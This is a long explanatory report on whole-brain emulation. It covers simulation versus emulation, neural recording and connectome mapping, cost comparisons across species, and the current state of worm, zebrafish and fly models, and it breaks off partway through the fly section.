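# Whole-Brain Emulation Across Species: Which Brains Come First, How to Verify Them, and What Cheap Minds Would Do to the Economy

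## What is a whole-brain emulation, and what does making one require?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that does what a brain does by reproducing the causal processes inside it. In the usual proposal, researchers scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run the software in place of the tissue. Science fiction writers have long called this "uploading".

The modern framework dates from a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the roadmap that followed, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom called the technology "only theoretical", listed the assumptions it rests on, and set milestones running from a worm through insects and mice to a human. They left economics and ethics for later, but thought that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, citing the economist Robin Hanson. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*,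 Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed developments since the roadmap and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on whole-brain emulation.

This report covers which brains researchers could emulate first, how an outsider could tell a faithful emulation from a poor one, and what would happen to wages, output and growth if animal or human minds became cheap to copy. The answers depend on what counts as an emulation and what its builders need.

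### What there is to copy

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down another fibre, the axon. A common laboratory worm has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

Most neurons in larger animals signal in spikes, electrical pulses that last around a millisecond. The physiologist Edgar Adrian showed in the 1920s that a sensory nerve fibre conveys the strength of a stimulus by how often it spikes.

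Synapses are the junctions where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. A mammalian neuron forms thousands of them. Some make the receiving cell more likely to spike and others make it less likely.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, work more slowly and over a wider area. They change how neurons respond to other inputs, and so affect mood, learning and attention. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008, while researchers today have validated sensors for only 12 to 15.

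### Emulation and simulation

A simulation matches a system's outputs, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a formal version. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*,  *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A model has its own state *X* and its own rule *F* for moving from one state to the next. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same as the brain's rule *f* once each model state is paired with a brain state.

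No brain would pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets it does something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original did.

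Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than its author's brain. A true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. However, people also invent childhood memories in good faith, and a faithful emulation of such a person would do the same. Still, the example shows that we should look for the difference in situations the training data did not cover.

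Fidelity is the degree to which an emulation's activity and behaviour match those of the biological brain. A model can have the right kind of internal structure and still be a bad emulation because half its parameters are wrong. A pure simulation may even predict the brain's activity better than such a model.

Whether emulation is feasible depends partly on how much detail it must capture. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Their central assumption, called scale separation, is that the details below some intermediate level can be ignored. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing what happens to its bits without simulating its electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep altering large ones. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation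 is probably infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected the right level to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the cell's chemistry. The question is still unsettled.

Usage varies outside this framework. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call an emulation a "mechanistic simulation". The philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating it, a distinction that brain-inspired hardware has made more pressing.

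### Recording, mapping and modelling

The work has three steps, and for any one animal their order is fixed, because mapping a brain destroys it.

Functional recording comes first, while the animal is alive. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. This method can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but too slowly to catch every spike. Implanted electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand cells. Voltage imaging, a newer optical method, is fast and may eventually cover whole small brains, but sessions tend to last minutes. All these methods record how often neurons fire, when, and in response to what.

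Different circuits can produce identical activity, so many model settings will fit passive recordings equally well. Perturbing the circuit helps researchers choose between them. In optogenetics, they place light-sensitive channels in selected neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light, and record how the others respond. This drives the circuit into states it would never reach by itself and shows which cells cause which effects.

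Researchers map the connectome, which shows which neurons connect to which, after the animal dies. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The map includes deep regions that no microscope can film in a living animal, and dead tissue doesn't move during imaging. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says that structural mapping has advanced extraordinarily over the past decade, while detailed recording from living brains remains difficult.

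A connectome made with electron microscopy records the shape of brain tissue but very little of its chemistry, so it can't show which receptor proteins sit at a synapse. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it lets researchers label proteins with antibodies. Shape also carries some information about function. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. This finding is encouraging, but it covers only one property in one brain region.

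Modellers combine the two kinds of data, using the connectome to decide which model neurons to connect and the recordings to set parameters such as how easily a cell fires and how fast it recovers. They used to adjust these parameters by hand, but now often use automated searches or gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks. They then test the fitted model on recordings held back from the fitting, and may give it embodiment, meaning a simulated or robotic body through which it senses and acts. Modellers find out only at this stage whether the earlier steps collected enough data, because how a model fails indicates which measurement it lacked.

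At present, a lack of data limits emulation long before a lack of computing power does. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. That is more than six times the number needed to model the worm, but there is still no great model of it.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed three steps: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. They hoped to deduce how neurons function from the scan itself, and marked this as a major uncertainty. The 2025 scheme also has three steps, but it starts with recordings of living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording human brains at cellular resolution will probably never be feasible, so for large brains they return to something like the 2008 hope. Researchers would learn how structure predicts function in small animals, where they can measure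 both, and then apply what they learned to brains they can only map. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), considers this the most promising path but also calls it speculative and unproven.

### Point neurons, compartments and update rules

The simplest spiking models are point neurons, which ignore the cell's shape. The standard one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks a single quantity, the voltage *u* across the cell's membrane:

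*τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)*

Incoming current *I*, scaled by the membrane's resistance *R*, changes the voltage. The leak pulls the voltage back towards its resting value *u_rest*, and *τ* sets how fast. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. Simulating this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, but the model leaves out things that real cells do, such as firing in bursts. Hodgkin–Huxley models, named after the physiologists who worked out the equations from squid nerve in 1952, add the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. They require from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

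Compartment models divide the cell into parts, each with its own electrical state, and let neighbouring parts affect each other. They can represent a dendrite that fires locally while the rest of the cell stays inactive. Some have thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are often enough. A more detailed model takes more computation to run, and because it has more parameters per neuron, it also needs more measurements per neuron in the earlier steps.

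These equations describe how a neuron responds at a given moment, while update rules describe how neurons and synapses change with experience. (Sandberg and Bostrom used "local update rules" more broadly, for whatever determines how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next.) One well-known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Some changes fade within seconds, and others last for hours. Over days and weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and prunes old ones.

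A model without update rules is a frozen emulation, which can respond but can't learn or form memories. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that such a model might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The memo treats the slower update rules as the critical uncertainty in whole-brain emulation because the methods that resolve individual synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse twice to see how it changes.

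The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be coherent but would drift away from the original person, somewhat as long-term drug use changes people. Its evidence is that antidepressants, sedatives, lost sleep and a single genetic variant all measurably change memory, emotion or thinking, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is confounded. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines also change how neurons respond from moment to moment, so their effect on memory can't be attributed to the update rules alone.

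### Scales and thresholds

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, although their published scales list eleven. All but four concern biology. Those four cover how complex the model's behaviour is, how much personality it shows, whether it can handle unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
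| Connectivity | Artificial or random | Simple statistical rules | Complex rules or a partial connectome | Complete, verified connectome |
| Neurons covered | Small circuit | One or more brain areas | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term only | More extensive | Full, with growth and pruning |
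| Neuron model | None given | Non-spiking units | Point neurons | Compartment models |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None or very coarse | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet, compares twelve landmark models and finds that none scores highly on every measure. The models are strong on connectivity and weak on behavioural validation.

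A "minimal brain emulation" requires much less than the right-hand column describes. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model that covers approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, includes a diversity of cell types, uses at least point neurons and runs at the timescale of spikes. Update rules are not required, so a frozen emulation can qualify. Meeting these requirements makes a model a candidate but doesn't show that it is faithful. Schons, who led the report, has a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which requires compartment models, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

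"Whole brain" also needs a threshold. The report sets it at 90 percent of the neurons, and the website at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. Both figures are conventions, and neither specifies which neurons a model may leave out. Under the report's threshold, the omitted 10 percent would be 30 cells in the worm and 8.6 billion in a human, and it could include an entire small structure that the animal can't live without.

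### Three different targets

"Emulating a mouse" can mean several things, and Sandberg and Bostrom kept them apart in their list of success criteria.

One goal is to emulate a generic member of a species, such as a mouse. The emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of mice and learns as mice do. Because it doesn't have to match a particular mouse, its builders can take the connectome from one animal and the recordings from others.

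An emulation can also aim to reproduce a particular individual. It must then resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. This alone is a low bar, since a poor copy of one mouse may still be closer to that mouse than to its littermates. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the emulation to retain most of the original's memories and skills, and thought that people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. That requires a map of that individual's brain, because only its synapses store what the animal has learned over its lifetime.

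The remaining target is a system that does the same work. Sandberg and Bostrom's version, the "social role-fit" emulation, can perform every task of some normally human job. They ranked it above individual emulation but conceded that the relation between the upper levels of their scale was unclear. For an employer, it hardly belongs on that scale, because a language model that did everything an accountant does would fill the role without emulating anybody. A very accurate emulation of a particular mouse, meanwhile, might do no useful work.

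Forecasts don't always specify which kind of emulation they cover. The 2026 memo interprets Schons's projection for a human brain as meaning a generic, frozen emulation, without any particular person's memories or the ability to form new ones. That interpretation may be uncharitable, because Schons lists plasticity as a necessary component.

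## Which features make one species' brain easier to emulate than another's?

Even the least demanding target, a generic frozen emulation, is much harder to reach in some animals than in others. Brains with more neurons are harder to emulate because modellers must map and fit every one, but neuron count alone is a poor guide. Difficulty also depends on how much tissue the neurons fill, whether light can get through it, whether biologists can engineer the animal's genes, and how closely one individual's brain resembles the next.

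### Neurons and volume

| Species | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Neurons per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 0.002 (whole body) | – |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 | 1.3 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 3.5 million |
| Honeybee | 1 million | about 1 | 1 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | 160,000 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 100,000 | 64,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 72,000 |
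| Elephant | 257 billion | 4–5 million | 57,000 |

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The bee's neuron count and the macaque's brain volume come from Collins's *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*. The macaque's neuron count is from a 2007 study by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. The brain volumes for the bee and the elephant are round textbook figures.

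The table ranks animals by how much there is to copy, not by how intelligent the copy would be. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nobody thinks it is three times as intelligent. Total neuron counts combine very different kinds of tissue. In humans, 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement and makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume.

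Neurons are also more thinly spread in large brains. If we divide each brain's volume evenly among its neurons, each fly neuron gets a cube of tissue about 7 micrometres wide, compared with 18 for a mouse and 24 for a human. Much of the extra space holds longer branches. The fly's small neurons leave less tissue to scan, but their branches are so fine that tracing them takes sharper images, and their cell bodies sit so close together that they are hard to tell apart in microscope images of a living fly.

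### What a wiring map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. In their summary sheet, they project about $1 by 2030. The last column below takes the cost of mapping the fly's brain at $1 per neuron and scales it by brain volume. The simplest alternative is to multiply the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in each brain.

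| Species | At $16,500 per neuron | At $100 | At $1 | Fly's $1 price, scaled by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | $5 million | $30,000 | $300 | $7,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | $1.7 billion | $10 million | $100,000 | $280,000 |
| Fruit fly | $2.3 billion | $14 million | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Honeybee | $17 billion | $100 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| Mouse | $1.2 trillion | $7 billion | $70 million | $1.5 billion |
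| Macaque | $106 trillion | $640 billion | $6.4 billion | $350 billion |
| Human | $1,400 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion | $4.2 trillion |

Estimates of mapping cost based on neuron count and on brain volume roughly agree for small animals but diverge for larger ones. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but about 10,000 times the brain volume, so its map would cost $70 million by neuron count or $1.5 billion by volume. For a human, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

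The cost of imaging a brain rises in proportion to its volume, because at a fixed resolution twice the tissue takes twice as many images. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running day and night, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. One of these microscopes could image a fly's brain in a little over two days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging it at the same rate would take one microscope about 192,000 years.

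Proofreading, where people correct the software's tracing mistakes, depends more on how long and branched the neurons are. It took 19 minutes per neuron in the fly but takes around 40 hours per neuron in mouse cortex, a 126-fold difference that is larger than even the difference in tissue per neuron. This overstates the average difference because the 40 hours refer to pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace, and most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, so the $100 cost of a fish neuron can't be used to estimate the cost of a mouse brain.

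Software is now taking over much of this work. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If that gain holds elsewhere, imaging will account for most of the cost, and volume will be the better guide to it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the bottom of that range, a rough estimate for imaging a mouse brain is about $700 million, ten times the $70 million that the whole map would cost at $1 per neuron. Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but it would lower the cost for both mice and flies, so the ratio between them would stay roughly the same.

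### Dead tissue and living brains

Enough money can cover these costs, however large they are. Fixed tissue doesn't decay, so a laboratory can cut it up, divide it among many microscopes and take years to image it. Twenty microscopes finish in a twentieth of the time that one would need, and if an image comes out badly, the operator can often take it again.

None of this works for functional recording. The animal has to stay alive with its brain intact, and the neurons have to be measured at the same time to capture how they affect each other from moment to moment. Adding microscopes also doesn't increase how deep into the brain researchers can see.

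*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examined what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse a thousand times a second, which is fast enough to catch each spike. It found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude, and that several limits were responsible.

Brain tissue scatters light. Visible and near-infrared light typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres before it changes direction, which blurs the image and mixes signals from different cells. Two-photon microscopes reduce this problem by using infrared light that excites the fluorescent protein only at the focal point. They can image 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into mouse cortex, and three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but a mouse brain is several millimetres deep. A larval zebrafish's brain is only a quarter of a millimetre thick and nearly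 transparent.

Electrodes and other implants can go deeper, but they take up room and give off heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that about 40 milliwatts of extra power would warm a mouse's brain by 2 °C, roughly as much as the tissue can take for hours without severe damage. That is about half a billionth of a watt for each of the brain's 75 million neurons, to cover both detecting its spikes and sending the data out. The implants would produce at least 75 billion bits of data a second, although compression might cut this ten- to a hundredfold. Marblestone and colleagues also assumed that the hardware should displace no more than 1 percent of the brain, or about 4 cubic millimetres.

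These numbers are rough, as Marblestone and colleagues acknowledged. The 1 percent limit was a first guess. The heat calculation left out cooling through the brain's surface, and an experiment lasting a minute or so could use more power because the brain takes two or three minutes to warm up. Instruments have improved greatly since 2013, and microscopes can now follow a million mouse neurons. But those are only about 1 percent of the brain, all near the surface, and are sampled about twice a second. Agents that make living tissue more transparent may let microscopes see somewhat deeper. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless consider imaging a whole mouse brain at cellular resolution physically infeasible.

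Extrapolating from past progress doesn't help much either. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) cites a proposed "Moore's law" under which the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 7.4 years. Electrodes now record a few thousand neurons at once, so at that pace they would need about a century to cover a mouse brain. Optical methods have grown faster, but scattering limits them.

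### Why a million neurons is a dividing line

Zanichelli and colleagues treat animals with fewer than a million neurons as a separate class, in which capturing every aspect of the brain is "increasingly plausible". Schons uses volume instead, and expects that nobody will fully record a brain larger than a cubic millimetre in the near term. Volume seems the better criterion, because a microscope can image only about a cubic millimetre of brain, and the number of neurons doesn't directly affect that limit. In practice the two thresholds nearly coincide. The honeybee's brain is at about both, and the mouse's is hundreds of times larger than the volume limit.

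Researchers can hope to measure both structure and activity in brains below the line. They would have to infer most of the activity from structure in brains above it, and that method is still unproven.

But a small brain can still be hard to record. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish's brain but only half of the worm's neurons, even though the zebrafish has 300 times as many. (*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* counts both as whole-brain recordings, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues say that no animal has yet met their 90 percent threshold.) One reason is that the worm wriggles. According to Schons, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can track. Many of its neurons also signal with small, graded voltage changes, which are harder to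 detect than spikes.

The fly's brain is hard to image because the fly breathes through air-filled tubes that run into it. These tubes scatter and distort light so badly that two-photon microscopes often can't see clearly beyond a tenth of a millimetre. Researchers can see roughly twice as deep if they cut away part of the fly's outer shell and the tubes nearest the surface. Zebrafish larvae are much easier to image. They take in oxygen through their skin for about two weeks, so they can be held in a block of gel under a microscope without anaesthetic. But they stay transparent for only a week or two, and their brains are growing the whole time.

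This is why recording methods rarely carry over from one species to another, while the slicing, imaging and tracing of dead tissue mostly do.

### Genetic tools and stereotypy

Calcium imaging and optogenetics both require neurons to make foreign proteins, so an animal with poor genetic tools is hard to study even if it is small. The fly has the best tools. With a technique called split-Gal4, researchers can often switch a single type of neuron on or off without directly altering the others. Zebrafish researchers have plenty of tools but less control over individual cell types. In humans, optogenetics isn't currently viable, and probes placed during brain surgery have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time.

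Stereotypy, or how alike individuals' brains are, determines whether researchers can pool data from different animals to build a generic emulation. The worm does best here. Its neurons are so consistent between individuals that researchers can identify almost every one by its colour in a strain called NeuroPAL, and one modelling group combined recordings from 284 worms. Still, 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much of that variation a model can safely ignore.

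Collins also rates the zebrafish as highly stereotyped. This is true of the overall layout of its brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that larvae a few days or even hours apart in age can differ substantially. Adult flies are more stable, although even genetically identical flies have their own lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left. In mice, experience rewires the brain enough that modelling memory would probably take several connectomes, each far more expensive than a fly's.

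### Species outside the usual five

The worm, zebrafish, fly, mouse and human get most of the attention because most of the relevant research is on them. Other animals look easier to emulate on some measures.

*Danionella*, a genus of tiny fish related to the zebrafish, stays transparent as an adult and has one of the smallest brains of any adult vertebrate. The zebrafish's worst drawback is that researchers can see into its brain only while it is immature and changing daily, and *Danionella* would avoid this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the species they could not cover.

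The parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* is about 0.2 millimetres long. Collins reports that its brain has about 8,600 cells and that researchers have traced a connectome, which they are now proofreading. But 97 percent of those cells have lost their nuclei, which probably makes the brain much harder to record than to map. A cell without a nucleus can't switch on a newly inserted gene for the glowing protein used in recording, or replace that protein as it wears out. Researchers would have to get the protein into the neurons before the nuclei disappear, and nobody has the genetic tools for that yet.

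Bees may be the most interesting case because a bee emulation would give researchers much more behaviour to check than a fish larva emulation would, though a bee has perhaps ten times as many neurons. Bees learn by watching each other, do simple addition and subtraction, and dance to tell nestmates where to find food. Collins says that existing electron microscopes could image a whole bee brain, and thinks that developing genetic tools for bees depends mostly on funding.

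The Etruscan shrew's brain is only 80 cubic millimetres, about a sixth the size of the mouse's. Its cortex is at most half a millimetre thick, so a two-photon microscope can image its full depth, but not the regions underneath. Collins suggests using the shrew as practice for the mouse. He is lukewarm about the rat, whose brain is roughly four times the volume of the mouse's, and he prefers the marmoset to the macaque as a first primate. A marmoset's brain is about 8,000 cubic millimetres, less than a tenth the size of a macaque's, and marmosets live in small family groups and vocalise a lot.

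Species probably won't be emulated in the order that biology alone would set, with *Danionella* and the bee soon after the fly, and the shrew before the mouse. Laboratories choose animals for which strains, atlases and trained colleagues already exist, and Schons thinks the first success will most likely be in zebrafish. Demand matters more among mammals. Fish larvae and flies have little clinical or industrial use, while the mouse is medicine's standard animal, and in 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million to a brain-mapping programme whose largest projects are on mice. Nobody has put comparable money into the shrew, although its brain would take about a sixth as much microscope time as a mouse's.

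## How close are emulations of the worm, the fish and the fly?

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal. The worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly are the closest candidates, and modellers lack something different for each. They have had a connectome of the worm since 1986 but still don't know what most of its synapses do. They can record activity across most of the fish's brain at once but don't yet have its connectome. They have an excellent connectome of the fly and a model that makes good predictions, but no whole-brain recordings that distinguish individual neurons.

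### The worm

White and colleagues spent about 15 years on the 1986 worm connectome. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens, as Zanichelli and colleagues recount. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which let current flow directly from one cell into another. It combines sections from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, but they still tend to miss some gap junctions.

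The main problem is learning how the mapped connections work: whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly, and how the receiving cell responds. A standard point-neuron model is a decent first guess for neurons that spike, but most worm neurons don't. Their voltages vary in a graded way that depends on each cell's own mix of ion channels, the protein pores that carry current across the membrane. Experimenters can measure these responses by patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass electrode onto a neuron. In the worm, they have to cut through a tough outer layer, hold the animal still and work on one or a few cells at a time. They have recordings for only a small subset of the channels.

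Some signals also bypass the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells far from the synapse. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used optogenetics and calcium imaging to measure how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, about a quarter of the possible pairs in a 302-neuron worm, counting each direction separately. Signals often took routes that the connectome doesn't predict, and many of the fast effects seemed to depend on neuropeptides. Modellers therefore can't treat neuropeptides as slow background, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

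The best-known attempt to build a worm despite these gaps is OpenWorm, an international open-science project that began in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described a simulation engine whose parts modellers could replace one at a time as better data arrived. By 2018, according to a later overview also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had joined c302, a framework for modelling the worm's neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulated soft body that moves through fluid or gel. The virtual worm could crawl, but signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so it couldn't sense where it was going. It also couldn't learn or follow a chemical to its source, and the modellers had to infer many ion-channel settings from other species.

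BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects a simulated worm's brain, body and environment in a closed loop. The worm senses an attractive chemical, its neurons respond, its muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. The brain has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments shorter than 2 micrometres, with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings and derived the settings of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and its simulation runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

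The simulated worm zigzags towards the chemical much as real worms do. When the modellers deleted synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches, activity across the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well. They also compared the correlations between neurons' activity in the model with those in calcium recordings, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. That is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the model gets the broad pattern right but many individual pairs wrong.

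Even that match is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to choose synapse properties that would reproduce observed activity, without constraining them to match the worm's known neurotransmitters. The resemblance therefore largely reflects this fitting. BAAIWorm is an impressive integration, but it covers less than half of the nervous system and only one kind of behaviour.

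Another approach is to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on pooled recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's activity from its recent past. The predictions stay accurate for about 20 seconds. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the training data doubled. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the networks would be simulations rather than emulations, because their internal workings need not match the worm's.

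In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, which is to perturb the neurons systematically until the input-output function of every one is known. This function gives a neuron's response to any combination of inputs, so it covers more than the pairwise effects Randi and colleagues measured. For example, a neuron may respond to one input alone but not when another is active. The proposal assumes thousands of hours of experiments. One of the largest existing datasets, from Atanas and colleagues, contains about 17 hours of recordings from some 60 freely moving worms, covering around 150 neurons in each worm.

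This seems the most promising plan for the worm, because the animals are cheap and researchers can pool results from many of them. But Haspel and colleagues haven't published a budget, and no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for years, argued in 2021 that worm research needed an equivalent of the Allen Institute, a large neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, but nobody has founded one.

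### The zebrafish larva

In 2022 Svara and colleagues imaged the whole brain of a five-day-old zebrafish in enough detail to show synapses. Software has traced the neurons and marked the synapses, but people are still proofreading the result. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the proofreading to take a few more years.

Another project may matter more for emulation. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish tracing its neurons, modellers will have both activity and wiring for nearly the whole brain of one vertebrate. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome within about a year, but in September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the fish work as ongoing.

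The recordings also have limits. Microscopes that capture most of the brain do so about once a second, but some of the fish's motor neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second during bursts. The fish can also see the light that the fastest of these microscopes use, which interferes with experiments on vision. Infrared two-photon microscopes avoid this problem and have recorded 52,000 neurons, but no faster than about once a second. Voltage imaging has reached 200 images a second for about a quarter to a third of the brain, but so far in only one fish.

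In all these experiments, researchers fix the fish's head in gel. A free larva swims in bursts of up to 10 centimetres a second, and when they move its chamber to keep it under the microscope, it swims less often and less far. Researchers therefore have little data on hunting, one of the larva's more interesting behaviours.

Without a finished map, modellers have worked on single circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) chose the one that holds the eyes still. When a fish looks somewhere new, a brief signal moves its eyes, and a circuit in the brainstem converts that velocity signal into a steady signal for position. They reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from this region and gave each neuron a firing rate that depends linearly on the rates of the neurons connected to it. The weight of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

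*w_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik*

where *n_ij* is the number of synapses from *j* onto *i*, and the sum counts all the synapses onto *i*. Earlier studies of neurotransmitters supplied the signs. The modellers then compared how strongly each group of neurons responded to eye position in the model and in calcium recordings from 20 fish. The model predicted the characteristic distribution of responses in each group, although all its wiring came from one animal.

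This is good evidence that a connectome can predict function in a circuit with a simple job. But the circuit contains about 3 percent of the brain's neurons, and the model doesn't simulate spikes.

Liu and colleagues' simZFish (2024) has a body but no connectome. It reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims to hold its place when the scene around it drifts. Liu and colleagues based its control network on recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and on the behaviour of 38. Each unit stands for the average firing rate of a population of neurons. The network receives images from two virtual eyes and drives a body of seven segments. Liu and colleagues also built the network into a robot, which kept its position in moving water by sight alone.

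The robot shows that the proposed circuit is sufficient for the reflex, but not that the fish uses it. No unit in simZFish corresponds to an actual neuron, so it is closer to a simulation than an emulation. Other models forecast activity across nearly the whole brain, but the earliest of them include neither wiring nor behaviour.

Perturbing neurons could help, as it might in the worm, but experimenters mostly stimulate regions of the fish's brain because it is still hard to target a single neuron reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone could perturb all 100,000 neurons within the short larval stage. Researchers would have to perturb a sample and infer the rest.

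### A fly brain with one free parameter

The fly has the most complete model. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, taken from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female's brain. Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from microscope images, and the modellers used these predictions to decide whether a neuron excites its targets (acetylcholine) or inhibits them (GABA or glutamate).

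Every neuron follows the same equations, a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

*dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / τ_m*,  *dg/dt = −g / τ*

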